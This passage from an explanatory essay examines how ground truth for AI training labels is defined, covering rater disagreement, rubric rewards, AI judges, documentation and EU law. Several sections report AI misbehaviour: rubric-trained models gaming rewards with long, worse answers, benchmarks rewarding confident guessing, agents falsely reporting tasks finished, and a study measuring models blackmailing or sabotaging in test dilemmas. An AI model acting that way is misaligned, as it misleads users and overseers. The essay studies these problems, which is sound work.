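μ represents the true label and β the difficulty of the item. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is difficult because "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. ρ represents the rater's stable tendencies, such as repeated mistakes about medical claims due to a lack of medical knowledge. σ represents temporary noise, such as tiredness. A standard curve converts Y into the probability of a correct label.

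For tasks without a single truth, they replace μ with μ + δ, where δ is a lasting difference in how a given rater interprets a given item. Two people may each consistently apply a different threshold for "offensive". A label then counts as an error only if it departs from the rater's own interpretation.

They tested both versions on 500 language-inference items. Four raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same raters reviewed all the labels and reasons, without knowing whose they were, and marked which ones made sense. For the shared truth, the researchers used the label with the most approvals. For individual truths, they counted an error when raters rejected their own earlier reasoning. The table shows how much the tendency to err varied, as standard deviations in log-odds.

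| Definition of an error | Variation between items | Variation between raters |
|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the shared truth | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| The rater later rejects the reasoning behind it | 0.05 | 1.19 |

The two analyses used the same labels and differed only in how they defined an error. Errors depend more on the item under a shared truth, but almost entirely on the rater under individual truths. A rater one standard deviation above the average has odds of error about a third higher in the first row and more than three times as high in the second.

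Ambiguity also had opposite effects under the two definitions of truth. Under the shared truth, the fitted model gives an average rater about a 6% chance of error on a clear item and 35% on an ambiguous one. Under individual truths, raters were somewhat less likely to reject their own reasoning on ambiguous items than on clear ones. Both results follow partly from how the researchers defined ambiguity, since they called an item ambiguous if the raters had accepted more than one label for it.

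Chew and colleagues also analysed which raters approved whose reasoning. They found that some pairs understood each other better than others, and concluded that individual truths describe the task better. Their figures seem to support a mixture. Under their formal test, individual truths should produce much more variation between label-writers and between pairs than between items, but the variances were 0.02 for label-writers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was in how readily each reviewer approved anything, which may only mean that strict reviewers want better explanations. The evidence for passing noise is also thin, because the study scored each label in two ways instead of asking raters to label the items twice. And four raters are too few to show how much people in general differ.

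A model that fits the ratings well can't settle whose judgement should count, even with thousands of raters. Chew and colleagues present their method as evidence about the structure of disagreement and leave the ethical question open. Suppose three pharmacists and six other people judge whether a dose is safe, and each group consistently gives its own answer. The data would show two stable interpretations, but the patient needs the pharmacists' answer. A model can also miss disagreement because the raters are too alike. If a developer had asked only supporters of legal abortion about the chatbot's reply, 90% would have called it even-handed, and the ratings would have looked like one correct answer with a little noise. A model can describe only the raters someone chose to recruit, and it can't show whether those who disagree should have a say.

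### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes an attempt to bring public opinion into the Model Spec, the published document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Mitchell Gordon, first author on the jury learning paper, was a core contributor to *Collective alignment*.

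Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different behaviour, and explained each ranking. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and looked for differences between the two rankings. A model and a researcher separately proposed changes based on these differences, which OpenAI then reviewed internally.

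The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec matching people's views. The model and participants disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

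OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rules on political content, but didn't adopt participants' preferences for allowing tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI reasonably argues for caution, since people who judge one reply at a time don't have to consider what happens when a chatbot produces targeted political persuasion for millions of users, or how a rule on erotica might affect children's safety.

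In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about public preferences, though the evidence was fairly limited. They all had to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that participants shared, left their disagreements for later research, and didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Participants could express a preference about erotica, but the company made the decision. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in more public feedback of this kind. A larger and more representative survey would improve the evidence, but it wouldn't give the public authority unless OpenAI also agreed to follow answers it disliked.

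## Do tests, rubrics and AI judges remove the problem?

Recent language models do much of their training without raters. A program compares a model's answer to a maths problem with a known answer, runs its code against a set of software tests, or checks every step of a formal proof, and the model earns a reward if its work passes. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No rater's mood affects the result, and flattery, which users may reward with a thumbs-up, earns nothing. Optimists think such rewards take opinion out of training, and that rubrics and AI judges can do much the same in subjects where no program can check the answer.

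### What a check leaves open

For some tasks, automatic checks largely remove the problem. 17 × 23 is 391 no matter who marks the answer, and a proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not mathematicians like it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes training with such checks as highly effective in maths and coding. In those fields, what the program checks is often nearly the same as what developers want.

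Somebody still has to decide what to check. A proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If a function should count the days between two dates and none of its tests includes a leap year, a version that ignores leap years earns the full reward. The team may also want code that is secure or easy to read, but a reward for passing the tests doesn't measure either.

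Matching an answer requires a definition of a match. An engineer might accept 0.33 for 1/3, but a number theorist wouldn't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists the scoring methods of ten popular benchmarks. Two of the maths benchmarks and part of a third benchmark, HLE, use a language model to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Kalai's team warns that such a grader may sometimes mark a wrong guess as correct.

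### What should "I don't know" earn?

Nine of those ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". If a model has narrowed a question down to five equally likely answers, guessing one of them has a 20% chance of being right. When a right answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of scoring, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

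Now let a wrong answer cost 1 point. The same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the model should admit that it doesn't know. In general, if the model's confidence is p and an error costs c points, guessing pays when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

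The penalty can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, with a 20% chance of being right on each.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Score of the model that admits ignorance | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 36 |

Which row to use depends on how bad an error is compared with an unanswered question, not on any fact about the questions. The decision to remove a skin lesion also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Someone playing a quiz would probably want the guess, while a nurse asking about a dose would not.

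Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but think this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions instead, as some national exams have done. One model can then be the best at every threshold, whereas without a stated threshold, a model that suits one will answer too often or too rarely for another. They also admit that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. Under them, a date that is off by a day loses as many points as one that is off by a century.

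Their case rests on incentives, not on an experiment that trains models under different penalties. Some evidence suggests that models can follow a stated confidence threshold, though imperfectly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, without a stated threshold, Google's Gemma 27B tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%. When the researchers gave it a threshold, the model gave too little weight to its own confidence, so a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold.

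### Who wrote the rubric?

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer, so developers increasingly have a person or a model grade replies against a rubric, a written list of criteria that often carry points. A prominent example is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which contains 5,000 conversations about health and was built with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points according to its importance, with negative points for things a reply should avoid. A model then checks which criteria a reply meets.

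A rubric is much easier to inspect than a reward model's single score, because anyone can read which criteria a reply met. But the number of points for each criterion is also a judgement. A rubric for replies to a parent whose six-week-old baby has a fever might give 10 points for telling the parent to get medical help at once and 3 points for each of six useful extras, such as how to take a temperature. A reply with only the urgent advice would earn 10 of 28 points, or 36%, while a reply with all six extras and no urgent advice would earn 64%. If the extras were worth 1 point each, the first reply would earn 63% and the second 38%. Two physicians could agree about every medical fact in the rubric and still disagree about these weights.

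Physicians also disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. OpenAI had physicians check this for 34 criteria of general importance, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree in about 65% of cases, compared with 77.5% for the physicians. On HealthBench's own measure, agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the grading model.

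Most of the variation in physicians' judgements depended on the particular case. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4%, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas identified missing information as one cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain but the conversation was clear. Clearer conversations would therefore help somewhat, but this distinction explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Nearly all cases had just two graders, so there was usually no majority to settle a disagreement.

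### Higher scores and worse answers

In 2026 several groups studied the effects of training a model on rubric scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical rubrics, then tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, the kind of checklist used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on the general criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

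| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on criteria scored separately and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A company that published only coverage would report an improvement. After training, the model's replies were four times as long, and important advice could be hard to find in them. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both general criteria for that case.

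The researchers found the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, but deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Easy points could make up for a missed decision, as in the imaginary rubric for the baby.

They then grouped the criteria, without changing their wording, so that a reply earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening answers by 42% recovered almost none. The version in the table also has clauses that cancel a group's points for serious failures, such as delaying urgent care. How a developer combines criteria is therefore part of the definition of ground truth, as is how they combine raters' votes. Even with grouping,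 the model still scored well below the level it had before training on appropriateness.

An AI model, not a physician, graded the answers on both measures. But two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. For writing, however, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. They disagreed on science, where one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%.

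One cause of such failures is a grader that misapplies the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader, and had three leading models check the grader's decisions. Among the medical criteria for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit, all three checkers rejected the weak grader's decision in 39% of cases early in training and 65% at the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The graders often accepted a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion or just mentioned the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly found that judges could still give credit for a criterion after the researchers had removed the information it required.

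The other cause is an incomplete rubric, which a better grader can't fix. In the terms used for human labels, this is a source of mismatch rather than the error that a careless grader causes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarizes a case in which, even with strong grading, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. Ninety per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something. The trained model's answers became more complete, but less concise and less accurate.

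Other evidence is more favourable. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that models trained on a reusable set of health criteria improved on a benchmark with different data and a differently organised rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that model-written rubrics worked better when the model had a reference answer, and that purely synthetic rubrics missed subtle criteria that matter in high-stakes fields. Developers can therefore improve rubrics by adding expertise. But both papers measured success largely with rubrics, so they could miss the kind of harm that appeared only when judges put the rubric aside.

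### Can an AI judge replace the rater?

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early attempt to replace many human labels with written principles. A model criticised and revised its own replies using these principles. It then chose which of two replies better fitted a principle, and Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices. People still labelled replies for helpfulness, but the harmlessness labels came from the model. The definition of harmlessness therefore consisted of the principles and the model's interpretation of them, as with classifiers that read a policy.

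Developers usually check an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this check can go wrong when more than one rating is reasonable. If a rater thinks a joke could fairly be called toxic or not toxic, a form with only those two options forces a choice. People and models may choose differently even when they see the same ambiguity.

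An invented example shows how much this can matter. A platform wants to block any reply that people could reasonably call toxic. Of 100 replies, 60 are clear and 40 could go either way. When forced to choose, human raters label all 40 borderline replies "not toxic". Judge A also labels those 40 "not toxic" but gets 5 of the clear replies wrong. Judge B gets all the clear replies right but labels all 40 borderline ones "toxic".

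| | Agreement with raters' forced choices | Correct decisions under the platform's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 55% |
| Judge B | 60% | 100% |

The usual check would select Judge A, which lets through every borderline reply the platform wanted to block.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by common methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. In a later version of the paper, which covered nine models and 11 rating tasks, the largest gap was 31%. Both figures are worst cases. The toxicity data also recorded only forced choices, so the estimates depend partly on assumptions about which other answers raters would have accepted.

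Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. Either change is inexpensive and would preserve information that a forced choice destroys. The developer must still choose the raters and decide how many of them have to consider "toxic" a reasonable answer before the platform blocks a reply. Guerdan and colleagues call that cut-off a policy decision.

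Some newer rewards don't need an AI judge to grade every attempt. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) computes part of the reward with small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether a claim is false. This was about 90 times cheaper than the grader it replaced. But the classifiers were trained on verdicts from that grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, so its standard for a supported claim still shaped the reward.

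### The people behind an automated benchmark

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI judges can tell whether computer-use agents, which are models that operate websites and software, have completed their tasks. The test needed trustworthy verdicts, and these took about 800 hours of human work, even though such tasks seem well suited to automatic checking because they either get done or don't. Annotators wrote some 1,500 tasks, of which about 800 survived checks by colleagues. Agents then attempted the tasks, and three annotators independently judged each attempt. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers discussed the case and decided. The benchmark contains 1,019 attempts, an average of about 47 minutes of labour for each.

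One of its rules defines success as more than a correct answer. The agent must also find or verify the answer in the software or on the website, or the attempt fails. A test that only compared answers would pass an agent that remembered a museum's opening hours instead of looking them up. The stricter rule makes sense for training an agent that people can rely on when the hours change, but a visitor who only wants today's hours may not care where they came from.

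Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI judges. The judges tended to be too lenient and often accepted an agent's false report that it had finished. On 284 hard attempts, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%, barely better than chance. The annotators had disagreed on most of these attempts, so the scores partly measure agreement with the senior reviewers. In a pilot study, even the best AI judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' automatic checks on about a quarter of desktop tasks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the judges, the checks or the tasks may be at fault.

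Robotics has similar problems. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods whose outputs are all called "reward". Some estimate whether a task is done, others how far along it is or which of two attempts is better. A robot that carries a cup to the table and then knocks it over makes progress for most of the video but fails the task. The researchers also tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots. When the camera view needed to judge the task was missing, none of the evaluators flagged it. They gave a score anyway, much like a model that guesses because "I don't know" scores zero.

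### Labels or explanations?

Developers can use tests, rubrics and AI judges to train a model on which outputs are good. They can also train it on the reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of improving Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. Their main test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Dataset sizes below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

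| Added training data | Size | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows use the same kind of dilemma, and the model behaves well in both. A label that recorded only the model's behavior would be the same for both, yet training on replies with ethical reasoning worked much better.

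The advice examples looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on them matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate set of automated audits, where training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on cases like the test risky because it can hide a problem from the test without removing it.

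The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the replies, not only on the advice format. As the last step in preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without that step the misconduct rate was 19%, close to where it started. The standard for quality therefore came from Anthropic's document and Claude's interpretation of it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they ran most experiments on small and mid-sized models. The audits were also automated, so they rely on a model's judgement of what counts as misconduct.

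Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide further evidence that explanations can resolve ambiguity in examples. They trained models first on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. This makes sense if the examples fit more than one principle. A chatbot that refuses to reveal someone's address may be protecting privacy or avoiding legal trouble, and the two principles lead to different replies when revealing the address would be legal but cruel.

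These results are a reason to explain a definition, as well as label examples of it, when a model will be used in situations that nobody has labelled. The definition is still just as contestable, since somebody has to write the explanation, and a bad explanation might affect the model's behaviour as widely as a good one. Developers still need labelled cases to check whether the model has learned what they meant. For a narrow fault, such as a particular jailbreak, Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on the relevant cases.

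## What should a laboratory write down about its labels?

A laboratory that buys preference labels has already written down much of its definition of ground truth. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training chatbots, the laboratory and the company supplying the raters agree on detailed instructions, covering priorities and corner cases, before the labelling starts. Outsiders normally don't see these instructions.

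### What laboratories disclose now

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT are the best-known exception. In a lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert reports that OpenAI later deleted the document. He recovered a copy and put it on the book's website.

The book states that, as of 2026, no open model (one whose weights anyone can download) has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The lecture says "very few" instead of "no" and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which the company used for its open Nemotron models, as the best examples. The two statements may differ only in how fully they require the methods to be described. Either way, someone who downloads an open model usually can't find out what question its raters answered.

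When a laboratory buys human labels, the default contract terms often forbid it to release them. Many newer teams avoid the expense of human labels by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. They then adopt someone else's definition of a good reply, perhaps without having read it. Lambert says that even for the leading models, outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI labels.

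Companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but the labels depend on what raters were told. Lambert calls the link from data to behaviour "largely unaudited". The intended behaviour and the instructions to raters can differ, as they did for InstructGPT, and outsiders know this because OpenAI reported it.

Makers of public research datasets disclose more, but often leave out the reasons for their choices and the effects. Högberg and colleagues looked at the online documentation for ImageNet-1k, the most used part of ImageNet, and found too little about its sources, classes and labellers for anyone to judge whether it suits a new purpose. A longer paper adds detail but doesn't discuss what difference other choices would have made. In the 1990s, researchers shrank each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, from 128 by 128 pixels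 to 28 by 28 because computers of the time couldn't handle more. Computers soon improved enough to handle the larger images, but people still shrink new images to fit classifiers trained on MNIST. Somebody might have changed the image size if the documentation had explained it and set a date for reviewing it.

Failing to document a step can do more harm than failing to explain the reason for it. Högberg and colleagues cite open collections of MRI scans whose makers hadn't documented some of their processing. That processing made the task artificially easy, and performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans. It affected the images rather than the labels, but an undocumented labelling rule could mislead users similarly.

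### What existing forms cover

*Datasheets for Datasets*, published in 2021, is a set of questions for dataset makers about a dataset's purpose, how they collected it, and its limits for future use. Högberg and colleagues would add questions about the ground truth. Dataset makers would explain how other choices could have led to different results, describe their uncertainties, list the conditions a new setting must meet before anyone relies on the labels there, and consider how often the labels need updating. Högberg and colleagues would also have conferences add ground truth to their checklists for authors and reviewers.

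The list of conditions looks like the most useful of these proposals because it gives the next user something to check. The UCI *Adult* dataset, a set of 1994 census records labelled by whether each person earned more than $50,000, was put together to demonstrate a data visualiser. Researchers have since used it for many other purposes, including studies of fairness. It would have taken almost no effort to add a line on what the $50,000 threshold was and wasn't meant for. Högberg and colleagues call for a standard vocabulary for such limits, but they don't supply one or show a completed form.

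Medicine has had reporting standards for longer. One of them, TRIPOD+AI, covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Farooq's *stratum-eval* restates it as a checklist of 31 items. Under the two that directly concern the label, researchers should clearly define the outcome the model predicts and describe how they measured it.

Farooq also filled in a longer record for a small sepsis model, built from 140 intensive care stays by 100 patients. Some of its entries would improve almost any documentation. Farooq names the one person consulted, a senior doctor, and states that nobody consulted patients. The record expires on 1 June 2027, or sooner if someone retrains the model, the criteria for sepsis change, or the hospital changes its rules for admission to intensive care. It also gives the highest acceptable share of missed cases, 15%, so a reader can see that the model exceeded this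 limit when it missed three of the seven men with sepsis in the test.

The record has no entry for the rule used to label sepsis. It describes the model's target only as "24-hour Sepsis-3 onset", and the rule appears later, in the data extraction steps. A stay counts as sepsis if the patient received at least one broad-spectrum antibiotic and, within the first 24 hours, had either raised creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) or less than a full score on a consciousness scale. This rule doesn't identify an onset time. Creatinine and the consciousness score are also two of the model's eight inputs, taken from the same 24 hours, so some of its AUROC of 0.905 may come from relearning the half of the rule that uses them.

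Farooq presents the model as a proof of concept, tested on only 35 stays, and readers can find the problem because the extraction steps are public. But the checklist marks both outcome items as complete. A tick confirms that a definition exists somewhere but doesn't show that it fits the construct. The record itself should therefore include the definition, in words that a doctor could dispute.

### What European law requires

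Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must have practices that cover several matters, including design choices, labelling, possible biases and gaps in the data. They must also cover "the formulation of assumptions", in particular about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent".

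That clause addresses mismatch, the gap between a label and its construct. A company that used health spending as its label would have to consider the assumption that spending represents illness. A separate paragraph requires data to be as free of error as possible in view of the system's purpose. Article 10 doesn't mention disagreement between labellers or the definitions a provider rejected, although "relevant design choices" could be read to include both. It also doesn't require providers to publish any of this.

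Providers don't have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. One of them is emotion recognition, where the assumption about measurement matters a great deal, since anyone who labels a photograph of a frown "angry" assumes that a face reveals a feeling.
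- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Lawmakers explained that the technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance were late. A system released before the relevant date will have to meet the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So a tool sold to private clinics in early 2028 and never redesigned could stay outside Article 10 permanently.

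Other rules, already in force, cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which comes with a *Model Documentation Form*. They can record most of a definition of ground truth on the form by describing how they annotated their data, what they designed the model to optimise for, and how and why they made their main design choices. But the suggested lengths are short, with a total of 300 words for annotation, data selection, synthetic data generation and rights to third-party data.

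The form's example of a good answer is that the developer trained the model on a dataset of human preferences "to align the model with human values". It doesn't include which humans, what they were asked or what happened when they disagreed. A provider could match that level of detail without disclosing anything about its definition of ground truth.

The entries on annotation, optimisation and design choices are for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not for companies that build products on the model. Authorities receive the information only if the AI Office requests it, and must then keep it confidential, according to the code's text as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. Companies building on a model can ask for anything else they need to understand its capabilities and limitations, and should normally receive it within 14 days, subject to trade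 secrets. The code only encourages providers to consider telling the public. It also exempts many models released under free and open-source licences, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so a laboratory that publishes a model's weights may have no duty under these measures to document its labels.

Providers have to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. A novelist might learn from the summary where a laboratory got its text, but a patient would need a different document to find out who decided what counts as good medical advice.

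### A record for one reward model

The laboratory could organize such a document under six headings, one for each choice in any definition of ground truth. Under each heading, it would record its choice, the main alternative it rejected, its reason, and who could reasonably object. The table shows an example for an invented reward model that scores a chatbot's replies to health questions in Britain.

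| Choice | Decision | Main alternative, and why it lost | Who could reasonably object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property named | Which reply better helps the user take a safe next step | Which reply the user likes more. Users often can't spot a medical error. | Users who want a full explanation |
| Cases included | 12,000 pairs of replies to questions that consenting adults typed in English | Questions written by doctors. These include details that patients leave out. | Parents asking about children, and people who don't write in English |
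| Evidence seen | The whole conversation, both replies and current national guidelines | The last message only. Earlier symptoms can change the right advice. | Patients, because no rater learns what happened to the user |
| Judge | 45 family doctors, plus 45 patients with long-term illnesses | Doctors alone. They may not notice jargon. | Nurses and pharmacists, who answer many such questions |
| Categories and instructions | "A", "B", "equal" or "both unsafe". A missed emergency counts as 19 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital. | Each doctor's own judgement. In a pilot, doctors would send someone to hospital at anything from a 1% to a 20% risk. | Emergency departments, which would see more healthy people |
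| Combining judgements | Three doctors label each pair, and the model learns the share preferring each reply. If they call the replies equal, three patients pick the clearer one. A senior doctor reviews any "both unsafe" vote. | A majority vote. It makes a 2–1 split look unanimous. | Doctors whom the senior doctor overrules |

The figure of 19 shows why the record needs this much detail. By the formula used for removing a skin lesion, a reply should send the user to hospital when the risk of an emergency is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If a user's chest pain has a 10% chance of being a heart attack, doctors following the instructions should prefer the reply that says to go now. If a missed emergency counted as only four times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, the threshold would be 20%, and they should prefer the reply that suggests an appointment tomorrow. With the figure in the record,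 an outsider who thinks the chatbot sends too many people to hospital can see which decision to challenge.

The entry for the judge also shows that the people who asked the questions didn't label the replies. Lambert lists whether the same people should do both as an open question in data collection, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, because people who judge replies to their own questions may reward flattery. But when the jobs are separate, a doctor labeling the replies has to guess what the user wanted to know.

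Below the table, the laboratory would report how often the labelers disagreed. In this invented case, the three doctors were unanimous on 61% of pairs overall but on only 44% of those about antibiotics. The breakdown matters more than the average because a company building a chatbot for sore throats can see from it that the labels are weakest on antibiotics, the topic for which it most needs them. The laboratory would also include results from any tests of rival definitions here.

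The version history might look like clerical detail, but it can decide what the reward model learns. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks and both sides use the early batches to narrow the goals and methods. The definition can therefore change while raters are at work. Suppose the six batches are equal in size, and after the second the laboratory tells raters to put more weight on brevity. For a certain kind of long reply, the share of raters who prefer it to a shorter one falls from 70% to 40%. Over the whole dataset the share is

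(2/6 × 70%) + (4/6 × 40%) = 50%

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on all six batches would give the two replies the same score, although neither version of the instructions produced an even split. Lambert expects laboratories to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, which would reduce this problem. But a laboratory can drop the labels that follow the old rule only if each label has a version number.

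The history should also name the model that wrote the replies. Laboratories prefer to collect labels on replies from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because different models write differently. Labels on an older chatbot's replies may mostly concern mistakes the new one doesn't make.

Finally, the record would list what triggers a revision. For the medical model, this could be a change in national guidelines, a fall in unanimous agreement below 50%, a serious complaint, or the passing of a year. Launching in a country where patients pay for emergency care should also count, because the figure of 19 is based on the assumption that a needless trip takes an afternoon of the patient's time, not a month of their wages. The record should also name a person who must decide within, say, 30 days of a trigger whether to relabel.

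### Cost, secrecy and readers

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, at least for a large project. The laboratory has to make all six choices anyway, and most of the work is writing them down while people still remember the reasons. If the record took $10,000 of staff time, it would add 2% to a $500,000 contract. Some entries require extra labels, such as the pilot and the second and third doctor for each pair, but those labels have other uses. Högberg and colleagues weigh the expense against the consequences of overestimating a model's performance and adopting it where it doesn't fit. They give examples but don't measure how much documentation helps, so the full record would be hard to justify for a weekend prototype.

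Waiting can also make a record impossible to complete. The mushroom dataset, for example, lost its "unknown" class, which could have been preserved by using one more letter as a class code in the file.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Good instructions take months of trial and error to write, and a competitor could copy them in a day. Contracts may also forbid a laboratory to release the data, but the record in the table contains no labels or conversations. A buyer with enough influence could also negotiate the terms before signing. The EU's form is a precedent for a compromise, since it already reserves some entries for authorities who must keep them confidential.

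A similar division would work for the medical model. The public could see the whole table, the overall disagreement, the date of each version and the triggers for revision. Independent auditors would also get the full instructions with their corner cases, each rater's results, the vendor's contract, and a sample of labelled conversations with personal details removed. The weight on a missed emergency should be public because it is a value judgement that affects every user. Hiding it would protect little, since competitors can choose their own weight.

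Auditors need the sample because the doctors may have read the instructions and still followed their own habits, in which case an accurate record of the instructions would not describe how the cases were labelled. An auditor could check whether the doctors applied the 5% threshold by relabelling a few hundred cases under the written instructions.

Users might also exploit what they read. For a classifier that blocks help with weapons, a list of borderline examples would show an attacker what gets through. Even in the medical case, someone who wants a dangerous dose of a sedative could learn from the corner cases which symptoms to claim. This risk is a good reason to show corner cases only to auditors, but a weak reason to hide who the judges were or what property they judged, since those facts would give such a person almost no help.

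The hardest objection is that nobody will read the record. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* argues that transparency is meaningful only if people get the information they need to evaluate a system. A patients' group would look for the weight on emergencies and for who was left out, while a company building an app would want to know which users and countries the labels cover. Neither would be likely to read a forty-page document, so the public part should fit on a page or two. Confidential entries may not be read at all, because under the EU's code authorities see them only after a request. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after a model's release, and it is quite possible that no outsider will ask for them in that time.

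A laboratory is less likely to neglect the record if other work depends on it, for instance if training can't start until the person responsible for the triggers has signed it. Some of the benefit comes even if no outsider reads the record, because whoever fills in the entry on instructions has to decide how bad a missed emergency is. Without the entry, 45 doctors would each have decided this alone, and the reward model would have learned some mixture of their answers that nobody chose.

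## How can a definition of ground truth be stress-tested?

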